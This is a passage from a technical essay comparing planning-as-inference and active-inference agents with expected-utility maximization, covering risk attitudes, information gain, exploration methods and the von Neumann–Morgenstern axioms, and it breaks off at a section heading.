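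Exact conditioning also undervalues actions whose success depends on the agent's own later choices. Suppose an agent can enter a room with ten buttons, one of which opens a safe, or take a lottery ticket that has a 20% chance of opening the same safe. The agent knows which button works. With an even action prior, β averages over the buttons, so entering the room has only a 10% probability of success. The agent therefore takes the ticket two-thirds of the time, even though if it entered the room, it would condition on success again and press the right button with certainty.

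*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) argues that planning needs its own type of inference. The paper expresses several types of inference as optimizations over a distribution q of states and actions. All of them share a term that favours high reward and penalizes improbable transitions, and they differ only in how much entropy they add to it.

Marginal inference adds the entropy of both states and actions, which is equivalent to summing over all trajectories. This is exact conditioning, apart from a constant that depends on the action prior. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference adds no entropy and finds the single trajectory with the greatest weight. Marginal MAP inference averages over chance events but selects one fixed sequence of actions. Planning inference adds the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, but not the entropy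 of the actions. It finds the best policy, which can respond to whatever happens. In the example with the buttons, it gives the room a success probability of 100%.

MAP inference and exact conditioning can favour different actions even in a single choice. At a temperature of 1, the best trajectory has a weight of 0.37 for the safe action and 0.3 for the risky one, so MAP inference selects the safe action, while exact conditioning slightly favours the risky one. MAP inference switches to the risky action only below a temperature of 0.83, whereas exact conditioning switches below 1.18.

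MAP inference is also sensitive to irrelevant detail. Suppose that playing safe involves a coin toss that affects nothing, and that the model records the result. This halves the weight of the best safe trajectory to 0.18, and MAP inference now chooses the risky action. The chance of each reward hasn't changed, so no utility function over rewards can explain the switch, and in this case a critic can't simply name the utility that inference has brought back.

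When the result of every action is certain, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference agree, and they differ more as chance plays a larger part. Lázaro-Gredilla and his co-authors tested this with value belief propagation, an approximate version of planning inference for problems with too many states to solve exactly. On 5,000 small random problems, it beat even the exact versions of the other types of inference when chance played a large part. When chance played little part, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because they had lost their only disadvantage while value belief propagation still had its approximation error.

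Another problem shows what goes wrong when a planner doesn't account for its ability to react later. An agent has seven time steps and must be at a goal location at the last one. Whenever it leaves the goal, it lands somewhere at random, so the move that takes it back depends on where it landed. It can also turn down a knob, which makes every move more likely to lead to the goal but reduces the final reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation left the knob alone, waited, and made the right move at the end, for a reward of 1. A planner that uses marginal MAP inference spent its first five actions turning the knob all the way down and got 0.33. It chose a new plan at every step, but evaluated each one as though it could never change it. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13.

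Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. Value belief propagation clearly outperformed an established marginal MAP planner in the two domains with the most randomness and was competitive in the other four.

These experiments are good evidence that planning inference produces better plans, but they show little about attitudes to risk. The random problems had only two possible rewards, all or nothing, so every increasing utility function ranks gambles by the chance of the better reward. In the competition problems, the researchers set their risk parameter at or near zero, which makes planning inference rank policies by expected reward.

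### Two uses of one temperature

The risk parameter, λ, appears in the quantity that planning inference maximizes:

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)]

If λ is 1, this expression has the same form as the optimistic backup at a temperature of 1. Planning inference then scores the risky action at −0.93 and always selects it. As λ approaches zero, the expression approaches the expected total reward, and planning inference always selects the safe action. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues explain the limit by rewriting the objective as the expected reward under q, minus 1/λ times the divergence of q's dynamics from the true ones. So q can alter the odds, as in exact conditioning, but when λ is close to zero, the penalty for divergence is so large that q has to leave them unchanged.

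The same paper adds an entropy bonus of size α to this objective, so one number controls how the agent treats chance and another, α, how randomly it acts. In a single choice, the agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(c/α), where c is the action's score from the formula above. The procedures discussed so far, except MAP and marginal MAP, correspond to different settings of these two numbers.

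| | λ near 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α near 0 | Ordinary expected reward: always safe | Planning inference with a taste for risk: always risky |
| α = 1 | Fixed-dynamics inference: safe 60% of the time | Exact conditioning: risky 52% of the time |

Exact conditioning requires the temperature α to equal 1/λ, so lowering the temperature to make the agent less erratic also raises λ, which makes the agent more willing to gamble. Fixed-dynamics inference keeps λ at zero whatever the temperature.

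A designer can rank plans by expected reward and still use exact conditioning. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mention a "selector" variable connected to all the rewards. If this variable picks one time step at random, and the probability of success rises in a straight line with the reward at that step, then the plan with the highest probability of success also has the highest expected total reward. This extends the straight-line likelihood to tasks with many steps, though the designer must again choose a likelihood that gives this ranking.

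### The planning correction

In *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) express each type of inference as minimizing the variational free energy plus a correction. The variational free energy is the KL divergence of q from a generative model that already includes the agent's goals. Marginal inference has no correction, MAP inference adds the full entropy of q, and planning inference adds only the entropy of each action given the state.

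In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) call this last addition the planning correction. It raises the total when the agent is uncertain about its own actions, so minimizing the total pushes the agent towards a single definite policy. Without the correction, they write, q can "commit to favorable state realizations that the policy alone cannot produce".

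They tested the correction in three grid-world games, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, the correction raised the success rate from 51.9% to 54.5%, which is within the margin of error. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, the success rate rose from 1.2% to 5.5%. In the third game, which involves collecting rocks of unknown quality, the average reward was 1.00 with or without the correction. Adding terms for information produced much larger gains, but how those terms relate to utility needs to be discussed separately.

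Nuijten and his co-authors present the corrected objective as equivalent to maximizing expected reward. The two are equivalent if q has to keep the true dynamics, or as λ approaches zero. Otherwise q can still alter the odds, with a penalty, and the correction removes only the agent's uncertainty about its own actions. In the example with λ = 1, adding the correction raises how often the agent takes the risky action from 52% to 100%. In their appendix, they keep a term for the dynamics and acknowledge that different values of λ correspond to different attitudes to risk.

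### Is the choice about algorithms or values?

Telling an agent to condition on success therefore doesn't settle what it will do. In the example, the favoured action changes with the type of inference even when the rewards, the exponential likelihood, the even prior and the temperature of 1 stay the same. This supports the critics' argument that a probabilistic model isn't enough. They had already pointed to the likelihood, the event, the temperature and the action prior. The type of inference can be added to that list because it determines part of the agent's attitude to risk.

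A defender can reply that this is a choice of algorithm, and that an engineer who switches to a faster way of sorting a list hasn't changed what she wants.

One way to test the reply is to ask whether the change gets the agent more of what it already wanted. By this test, the defender is right about both the ten buttons and the knob. With the ten buttons, planning inference opens the safe every time and exact conditioning opens it less than half the time, although both define success the same way. The planner that turned down the knob also did worse by its own standard, because it preferred a reward of 1 to one of 0.33 but failed to infer that it could get 1.

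Exact conditioning and fixed-dynamics inference give different answers for the safe and risky actions. With only two actions and three possible rewards, both procedures can be carried out exactly, so more computing power won't bring their answers together. At a temperature of 1, exact conditioning gives the agent a 38.2% probability of success and an expected reward of −1.21, while fixed-dynamics inference gives it 37.9% and −1.16. Each does better by its own measure, so which algorithm is better depends on whether we judge by expected reward or by the expected exponential of reward.

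A stronger version of the defender's reply is that holding the dynamics fixed corrects a factual error. Nobody controls the odds of the risky action, and an agent that expects to win 76% of the time is wrong. This error would matter a great deal if the agent used that figure for anything else, such as deciding how much of its winnings to spend in advance.

But the agent doesn't need the false forecast to prefer the gamble. Its score for the risky action, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.135, uses the true odds. A gambler who knew she would lose 70% of the time, and whose utility was the exponential of reward, would make the same choice. Correcting the forecast therefore doesn't settle how the actions should be ranked. Freezing the dynamics corrects the forecast, but it also replaces the exponential of reward with reward itself. The facts about luck justify only the first change. Some researchers use the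 exponential deliberately. *Beyond Expectation* (2026), for example, describes a reinforcement learning method built on exponential utility, with a parameter that sets the agent's risk preference.

Defenders have a stronger case with all-or-nothing goals, such as a block tower that either stands at the target or doesn't. Planning inference then chooses the policy most likely to succeed, whatever the value of λ, so there is no need to set an attitude to risk. Fixed-dynamics inference is of little use for these goals when outcomes are uncertain. It averages the logarithm of the probability of success over the possible outcomes, and this logarithm is minus infinity for a failure. Any plan that could fail therefore scores minus infinity, and the agent can't tell a plan that nearly always works from one that never does.

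With graded rewards, the reply works if the designer intends the rewards as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Expected reward is then the right standard, exact conditioning gets the ranking wrong, and holding the dynamics fixed is a technical correction. But the designer has then written an explicit utility function, and the inference is a way of maximizing it.

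## Whether seeking information goes beyond a utility over outcomes

Critics usually answer the claim that inference removes the need for a utility function by identifying a utility over outcomes that the procedure maximizes. This is harder for an agent that also acts to learn. Active inference agents choose plans partly for the information they expect to gain, even if they will never use that information, and a utility over events in the outside world doesn't seem to account for this.

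### Expected free energy

The score that produces this behaviour is expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives its most common form for a plan *a*:

G(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

Here *o* stands for future observations, *s* for hidden states, P̃ for the agent's prior preferences and Q for its predictions. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G. The first term is low if the agent expects observations it prefers. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, and its average is the expected information gain. Because both terms are averages of logarithms, they have the same unit, the nat, and can be added.

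In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four formulas from the literature and find that nobody has rigorously justified the sum above. A related version, which compares predicted and preferred states instead of observations, has been justified, but the information-gain formula doesn't follow from it. The two versions also allow different preferences. Suppose the world has two possible states and a sensor reports the correct one 60% of the time. Even if the world were always in the state the agent wants, the agent would get the matching reading only 60% of the time, so no preference over states corresponds to wanting that reading 80% of the time.

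### A box with a ball in it

Suppose a box contains a red or a blue ball, and an agent can open the box or leave it shut. Nothing the agent does later will depend on the colour. Its prior preferences assign a probability of about 45% to seeing a shut box and 27% to seeing each colour, so opening the box fits those preferences 0.5 nats worse than leaving it shut. Opening it reveals the colour for certain.

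| Probability that the ball is red | Information gain from opening | G if it opens the box | G if it leaves it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.29 | 0.79 |

The agent opens the box if its probability for red is between about 20% and 80%, and otherwise leaves it shut. No fixed utility over the colour of the ball and the state of the box can produce this pattern. An expected-utility agent that leaves the box shut when it is certain of red must rank "shut and red" above "open and red", and likewise for blue. Leaving the box shut is then better whichever colour the ball is, so the agent would never open the box, even at 50/50.

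Wei notes that the expected value of a fixed reward is linear in the agent's beliefs, while information gain is concave, so it can be zero when the agent is certain either way and positive when it is unsure. The defenders of inference are therefore right that the information term adds something that a utility over external outcomes can't represent.

### What information is worth to an expected-utility agent

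Expected-utility agents also look for information, but only because it helps them make better choices later. Suppose an agent wins 1 if it correctly names the colour of a ball and 0 otherwise. If two colours are equally likely, it expects to win 0.5 without looking and 1 if it looks first, so looking is worth 0.5. If it is 90% sure of the colour, looking is worth only 0.1. Wei takes this definition of the value of information from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who asked in 1966 what someone would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve her uncertainty.

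The value of information in this sense is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change its choice, and it rises with the stakes. With a prize of 1,000, looking is worth 500 when the odds are 50/50. The information gain is 0.69 nats whatever the size of the prize, even if there is no prize.

To calculate the ordinary value of information over many steps, an agent must plan what it would do under each belief it might come to hold. Standard active inference instead scores fixed sequences of actions, as though the agent would learn nothing along the way, so it leaves out the benefit of reacting to what the agent finds out. Wei argues that the information term partly makes up for this omission.

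To support the argument, Wei derives upper limits on how much reward two such planners lose compared with the best possible agent. The limit is lower for the planner with the information term. This suggests that the term helps, but that planner could still lose more in practice. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, which is more than an agent could gain by learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true.

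*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) reports an experiment in a T-shaped maze, with a reward hidden in the left or right arm and a cue below the junction that reveals which arm to choose. An agent with information terms visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two agents without those terms never visited the cue, and they succeeded in 48% and 52% of episodes. One used ordinary inference with prior preferences, and the other added the planning correction. The information-seeking therefore came from extra factors that the researchers added to the model to make informative plans more probable, not from either form of inference.

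The two unsuccessful agents also didn't account for how the cue would change their beliefs. An expected-utility planner that did would go to the cue too, because seeing it raises the chance of reward from 50% to 100%. The experiment therefore supports including information in planning, but it doesn't show that information has to be a goal in itself. The same researchers found no benefit from the information terms in a larger task, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. Agents with and without those terms succeeded in 89% of episodes, probably because an agent sees the key and door as it moves around anyway.

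A newer version of active inference, called sophisticated inference, plans for what the agent will learn. Wei points out that this method already includes the ordinary value of information, so its information term adds to that value instead of replacing it. Such an agent may spend too much time gathering information and too little using it.

### Letting utility depend on beliefs

A critic can still find a utility function for the agent with the box by letting utility depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on the world. Suppose the agent loses 0.79 if it leaves the box shut and 1.29 if it opens it, plus the entropy of its final belief about the colour. At 50/50, its total loss is 1.49 if it leaves the box shut and 1.29 if it opens it. If it is already certain of the colour, the totals are 0.79 and 1.29. This agent opens the box in exactly the same cases as the active inference agent.

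The rho-POMDP is an established form of this idea. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state directly and acts on its beliefs about it. A rho-POMDP extends this by attaching rewards to the beliefs themselves. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) interprets expected free energy in this way, and Wei writes it as a reward on belief states. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) write that it "cannot be written as a reward", because information gain depends on the agent's beliefs. Their statement therefore applies to rewards on states or observations, not to rewards on beliefs.

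The theory rules out much less if utility can depend on beliefs. When utility depends only on external outcomes, free information never does harm, and it is worthless if it can't affect a decision. Neither has to be true when utility depends on beliefs. Such a utility function could describe someone who refuses to hear the result of a genetic test, or someone who pays people to flatter her. If a theorist may choose the function after watching what an agent does, we can predict almost nothing about what the agent will do next from the claim that it maximizes utility.

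Expected free energy is more specific than this. For example, it predicts that the agent will open the box at 50/50 and leave it shut at 90/10. But that follows from choosing information gain as the function of beliefs, and calling the result a utility doesn't add to the prediction.

Still, a preference for knowing things isn't artificial. An astronomer may want to know how a distant galaxy formed without planning to do anything with the answer. So the critic seems right that curiosity can be part of what an agent values, and the defender seems right that this value is not about outcomes in the outside world.

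The designer also has to decide how much reward a nat of information is worth. Wei points out, as do Nuijten and de Vries, that if the prior preferences are proportional to the exponential of reward divided by temperature, the agent maximizes expected reward plus the temperature times the information gain. Suppose opening the box reduces reward by 0.5. At 50/50, the agent opens it only if the temperature is above 0.72.

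### When active inference maximizes reward

This weighting explains why the two approaches agree as the temperature approaches zero. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that, in this limit, any plan that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward. If several plans are equally rewarding, the agent chooses the one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which they describe as keeping its options open. When the agent can't see the states directly, the tie-break also favours informative observations.

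How far ahead this works depends on the planner. The standard scheme weights each sequence of actions by exp(−G), adds up the weights of all sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. In the zero-temperature limit, this maximizes reward for decisions one step ahead but not in general for longer ones, because the totals include later actions that the agent wouldn't choose when the time came. Sophisticated inference works backwards from the last step, assuming the agent will make the best choice at each later step. It maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards and that its inference is exact, which Da Costa and colleagues say isn't generally true of sophisticated inference in practice.

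Away from this limit, information gain can change the agent's choice between the safe action and the risky one. When the agent can see the state of its world, an observation reveals the outcome exactly, so the information gain equals the entropy of the outcome. The safe action has a reward of −1 and no entropy. The risky action has a mean reward of −1.4 and an entropy of 0.61, so at a temperature of 1 it scores −0.79 and the agent takes it. Below a temperature of about 0.65, the agent takes the safe action.

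Exact conditioning also favoured the risky action at a temperature of 1, but only because it overestimates the chance of the better outcome. The active inference agent gets a bonus for the unpredictability itself, and the bonus would be the same if the chances of 0 and −2 were reversed.

So active inference matches reward maximization when the information term has too little weight to do more than break ties. The theorem shows that an active inference agent can act as a reward maximizer does, but it doesn't show that curiosity is a preference for reward. Da Costa and his colleagues think people are not pure reward maximizers, because experiments find that people explore and keep their options open. They also say gathering information generally brings more reward in the long run, so this behaviour could partly reflect the ordinary value of information.

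### What the information term adds in practice

An information term can affect a decision only if some plans would teach the agent more than others. In simple models where the state changes linearly with the agent's actions and all the noise is normally distributed with a fixed variance, uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whatever the agent does. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) proves that information gain can differ between plans if the observation noise depends on the state, as it would for a robot that sees better in some places than in others.

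Nuijten and colleagues also added information terms in the grid-world games they used to test the planning correction. The success rate in Frozen Lake rose from 54.5% to 95.9%, because the agent learned to use a step to switch on a more accurate sensor. In the rock-collecting game, the average reward rose from 1.00 to 4.01. The agents without the full set of information terms all walked straight to the exit, because collecting an unchecked rock lowers the reward on average and they assigned no value to checking. In Wumpus World, the agent with all the terms succeeded in 40.7% of episodes, compared with 24.0% for the best agent without them all.

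These planners hold their beliefs about the layout fixed while they plan, so the games have the same limitation as the T-maze. A planner that maximized expected reward and accounted for what it would learn would also have a reason to check a rock.

Nuijten and de Vries tested a harder case, in which the agent has to learn how its environment works from scratch. They used four control problems in which the agent gets no sign of progress until it is close to the goal. Each agent had ten episodes per problem, with ten random starting points for its neural networks. The results measure the share of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal.

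| Problem | With information terms | Without them | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 75% | 0% | 3% |
| Drive a car up a steep hill | 38% | 0% | 32% |
| Swing up a two-link arm | 21% | 0% | 3% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 5% |

When the goal is too far away for the planner to foresee reaching it, every plan fits the preferences equally well. The agent without information terms then has no reason to move, and does worse than one that acts at random. In the cart problem, an agent can discover the goal through random movements, so the information terms made no difference. Nuijten and de Vries also compared their agent with a standard planner that received an exploration bonus, using the best bonus weight for each problem. The standard planner reached 27% on the pendulum and 13% on the arm. Their own agent used one preference scale for all four problems,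 though they expect larger problems to need a different one.

An agent can also seek too much information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which an agent that sought only information kept ordering tests well after it was confident of the answer. The agent that minimized expected free energy usually settled on an answer after about 8 to 12 steps.

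These experiments measure success over fairly short periods. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, examine the long run and reach a less favourable conclusion. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that raises each action's estimated value to allow for possible error. They measure regret, meaning how much worse each method does than an agent that knows the environment.

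A bonus for information gain can shrink too quickly to correct an unlucky early estimate, so an agent may permanently abandon the best action. As the agent repeats an action, the error in its estimate typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tries, while the information gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Between the hundredth try and the ten-thousandth, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the information gain by a factor of 100. For any fixed weight on information, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state problem in which the agent permanently abandons the best action with probability at least 1/24, so its average regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

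They repair the agent by using the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of values at stake. Its regret then grows only with the square root of time. This guarantee is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, so they find no advantage to seeking information when the reward is fixed. They do find an advantage when someone chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then lose reward at an almost constant rate, while a version of the repaired agent keeps its square-root guarantee because it has learned about the whole environment, not only the parts that mattered for earlier goals.

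This doesn't contradict the results on the pendulum, where the main problem was finding the goal at all. The theory concerns the worst case over many episodes. Together the results suggest that general curiosity is most useful to an agent that hasn't yet found its goal or doesn't know what its next goal will be. An expected-utility agent in that position would also value general knowledge, as a means to outcomes it may later want.

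### Is the probability of optimality a real probability?

Standard control as inference lacks an information term, which causes problems when the agent doesn't know the rewards. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that these problems come from confusion about what the method's probabilities mean. The method gives each action a "posterior" probability of being optimal, but this number generally has little to do with how likely the agent should think the action is to be best.

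In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent considers these equally likely. Every other action pays 0.999. The agent should therefore give actions 1 and 2 a 50% chance each of being best and the others no chance.

The soft policy uses only the expected rewards, which are 1 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and 0.999 for the rest. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it gives action 2 a probability of 0.4%, action 1 a probability of 1%, and the 98 actions that the agent knows are worse than action 1 a total of 98.6%. The agent needs about 270 tries on average to learn action 2's reward. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, and at 0.1 the chance of choosing action 2 is about one in two million per try.

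An agent that maximizes total expected reward tries action 2 immediately if it has more than three rounds to play. If action 2 pays 2, the agent keeps choosing it and loses nothing. If it pays −2, the agent loses 3 compared with action 1 and never tries it again. Its average regret is therefore 1.5. The agent's utility depends only on rewards, and it explores entirely because of the ordinary value of information.

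In most realistic problems, this calculation is too large to carry out. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, needs less computation. In each round, the agent draws one possible world according to its current beliefs and takes the best action for that world. Its chance of choosing an action therefore equals its actual probability that the action is best, which is 50% for action 2. If action 2 is good, the agent loses 1 on average before trying it, and if action 2 is bad, the agent loses 3, so the average regret is 2. By contrast, the soft policy's regret grows with the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

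The soft policy averages over the agent's uncertainty about an action's reward and then takes the exponential. K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced earlier, fixes the soft policy by taking the exponential for each possible reward before averaging. At a temperature of 0.1, action 2's possible reward of 2 dominates this average, and the agent chooses action 2 with a probability of 99%. In problems with many steps, K-learning approximates this calculation with a bonus that shrinks each time the agent tries an action, and it adjusts the temperature on a schedule. K-learning's regret in the example is at most 2.2.

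Exact conditioning also averages exponentials, which made the agent too optimistic about luck. That optimism is misplaced in a gamble with known odds, because a good result doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. It is useful here because action 2's reward is fixed and the agent can discover it. If the reward is good, the agent can collect it in every later round, and if it is bad, the agent can stop.

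O'Donoghue and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger task, where the agent must make the right move at every step to reach the only reward in a grid. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, but the soft method didn't. They add that soft methods often work very well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

K-learning's numbers aren't the agent's real probabilities either. From the same evidence, it gives action 2 a probability of 99% at a temperature of 0.1 but 1.4% at a temperature of 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a limit on how far K-learning's policy can be from the real probabilities. This limit ensures that the agent eventually tries any action that might be best. The remaining gap depends on the temperature. O'Donoghue first derived the method from an exponential utility that favours risk.

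A defender of the standard construction can say that its posterior is only a device for calculating a policy, and O'Donoghue and colleagues accept this as a legitimate use of the mathematics. But the defender then can't also claim that the agent relies only on probabilities in the usual sense of degrees of belief based on evidence. The model's forecasts are probabilities of that kind, whereas the posterior over actions also depends on the reward scale and the temperature, neither of which is evidence about which action is best.

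Thompson sampling comes closer to what the defender wants, since it chooses actions according to real degrees of belief. But those beliefs are about which action is best, which in this example means which one yields the most reward. Without a reward function or some other ranking, "best" would be undefined and the agent could not form these beliefs.

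## What the coherence theorems imply for agents that infer their actions

Every agent discussed so far ranks outcomes using something such as a reward, a target state or a distribution of preferred outcomes, and critics have had to look for the matching utility function case by case. Decision theory offers a more general argument, which depends only on whether an agent's choices are consistent, not on how it computes them. The argument relies on coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximized expected utility.

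### What the theorems prove

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between gambles with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.
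- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

People break the independence axiom more often than any other. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But he also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he risks getting nothing either way. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing added to each, so his ranking should have stayed the same. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $3 million has less than twice the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it has more than twice the utility.

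The proof of the theorem has much in common with control as inference. By continuity, the agent likes each prize exactly as much as some chance of the best prize. For the woman who was offered £40 or a coin toss, £40 is as good as a 60% chance of £100. Independence then lets her replace the £40 in any larger gamble with that chance, so an even chance of £40 or nothing becomes a 30% chance of £100. Every gamble reduces to some probability of winning the best prize, and that probability is its expected utility. The last step assumes that she cares only about the overall odds, not the number of stages needed to settle them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a separate axiom, Reduction.

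Savage's theorem doesn't need known probabilities. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat or stay in her home town. She is uncertain about the state of the world, including whether the boat is seaworthy. Each action has an outcome in each possible state, such as living on a boat with storm damage. If her preferences among all such actions satisfy Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she had a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. An inference agent already has explicit probabilities, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to it more directly.

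Both theorems show that a utility function fits the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem may differ from the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that some other formula may match her psychology better. They add that the best explanation of such preferences still seems to be that she has those beliefs and desires. That is a reasonable guess about a person, but there is less need to guess about a program, because an engineer can inspect it. An engineer inspecting Attias's planner would find a target state and a deadline, but no table of utilities.

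So the theorems are not evidence that an inference agent has an explicit utility function, but they do establish when it has an implied one. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's choices maximize the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. An agent with no implied utility function over some set of outcomes must therefore break at least one axiom.

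### Picking the action most likely to succeed

Consider an agent that conditions on a fixed success event, has an even action prior and always takes the most probable action. Bayes' rule has already supplied its implied utility function, the probability of success given each outcome, so it should satisfy all four axioms. If a gamble gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, then

P(success) = p × P(success | X) + (1 − p) × P(success | Z)

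Suppose X succeeds with probability 0.9, Y with probability 0.3 and Z with probability 0.5. Mixing each of X and Y evenly with Z gives success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, so X's mixture still ranks above Y's, as Independence requires. Completeness and Transitivity hold because probabilities are numbers, and Continuity holds because the probability of success changes smoothly with the mixing probability p.

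This depends on using the same event for every choice. Suppose an agent instead defines success, each time it chooses, as winning the largest prize on offer. It prefers £100 to £40, because only the £100 counts as success. Now suppose it chooses between a gamble that pays £200 or £100 with equal probability and one that pays £200 or £40 with equal probability. Only the £200 counts as success, so both gambles succeed half the time and the agent is indifferent between them, which violates Independence. The agent would also give up a certain £40 for any chance of £100, even one in a million, which violates Continuity. It chooses entirely by inference but has no implied utility function over prizes.

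### Sampling from the posterior

Many inference agents sample their action from the posterior instead of taking the most probable one. Suppose two actions are equally probable under the prior and succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Such an agent takes the worse action a quarter of the time. If success wins £100 and failure wins nothing, anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the 90% chance, whatever her attitude to risk. A utility function that assigned the same value to £100 and nothing would permit the agent's behaviour, but it would also permit choosing between the actions in any other proportion, so it couldn't explain why the agent takes the better action three times as often.

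Over many choices the agent succeeds 75% of the time, although it could have succeeded 90%. An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to accept this, because the expected utility of a mixture of options is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed that of the best option.

Whether the agent has an implied utility function depends on what counts as a preference. If every choice expresses a preference, the agent contradicts itself whenever it chooses differently between the same two options. If a preference is a tendency to choose one option more often than the other, roughly as in random utility models, the agent satisfies all four axioms, because it favours whichever action is more likely to succeed. The randomness also makes the utility easier to measure. An observer who sees the agent choose one action three times as often as another can infer that the first is three times as likely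 to succeed. If the agent always picked the better action, the observer could infer only which action was better.

Under the tendency interpretation, an agent does worse as the number of bad options grows, although the interpretation seems reasonable for a choice between two options. If nine actions succeed 30% of the time and one succeeds 90% of the time, the agent takes the good one only a quarter of the time, and its overall success rate drops to 45%. Adding options never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off if it knows what they do.

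### Paying for a second button

A soft policy with an entropy bonus also chooses at random, and it values doing so. As the derivation of fixed-dynamics inference showed, such an agent maximizes expected reward plus the temperature times the entropy of its choices. At a temperature of 1, it values a choice between two actions that are each worth 0 at ln 2, or about 0.69. If a coin flip picks the action instead, the agent values the flip at 0, even though it takes each action half the time in both cases.

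The agent violates Independence, which requires a mixture of two options worth 0 to also be worth 0. Under the textbook's longer list of axioms, one could say it violates Reduction instead, because its preferences depend on where the odds come from.

Suppose the agent has one button, worth 0, and a salesman offers it a second button that does the same thing. The agent values having two buttons at 0.69, so it would buy the second one for 0.5 and end up with a total reward of −0.5 instead of 0. A third button would be worth another 0.41 to it. Each additional button is worth less than the one before, but their total value has no upper limit.

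A fixed action prior removes this weakness. The agent loses the temperature times the KL divergence of its action distribution from the prior, instead of gaining from entropy. If the prior gives two identical buttons 50% each, the agent neither gains nor loses by choosing evenly, so the duplicate adds no value. The table compares the two versions at a temperature of 1, with the prior always even.

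| Situation | Value with entropy bonus | Value with fixed prior |
|---|---|---|
| One action worth 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two actions worth 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ten actions worth 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| A choice between 0 and −1 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| A lottery with a 73% chance of 0, otherwise −1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

In the choice between 0 and −1, both versions take the better action 73% of the time, so the lottery in the last row gives them the same odds as choosing for themselves. The agent with the entropy bonus still prefers to choose. The agent with the fixed prior prefers the lottery, because it penalizes any departure from its prior. It would also give up as much as 0.38 to have the worse action removed. So the fixed prior stops the agent from trading for duplicate actions, but the agent still breaks the axioms because it undervalues its own choices.

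The remedy also depends on how the designer lists the actions, as in the example where the agent could press a button with either hand. If the designer adds a copy of the worse action and spreads the prior evenly over all three actions, the value drops from −0.38 to −0.55.

Contrary to an assumption in the debate, whether an agent's equations include a utility function is a poor guide to whether its choices fit one. Attias's planner has no reward in its equations, but it has an implied utility function. The soft agent's equations contain an explicit reward, but it strictly prefers a 73/27 mixture of two actions to either action alone. No utility function over trajectories can reproduce that preference, even one that depends on which button the agent pressed.

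### Pitis on chance and choice

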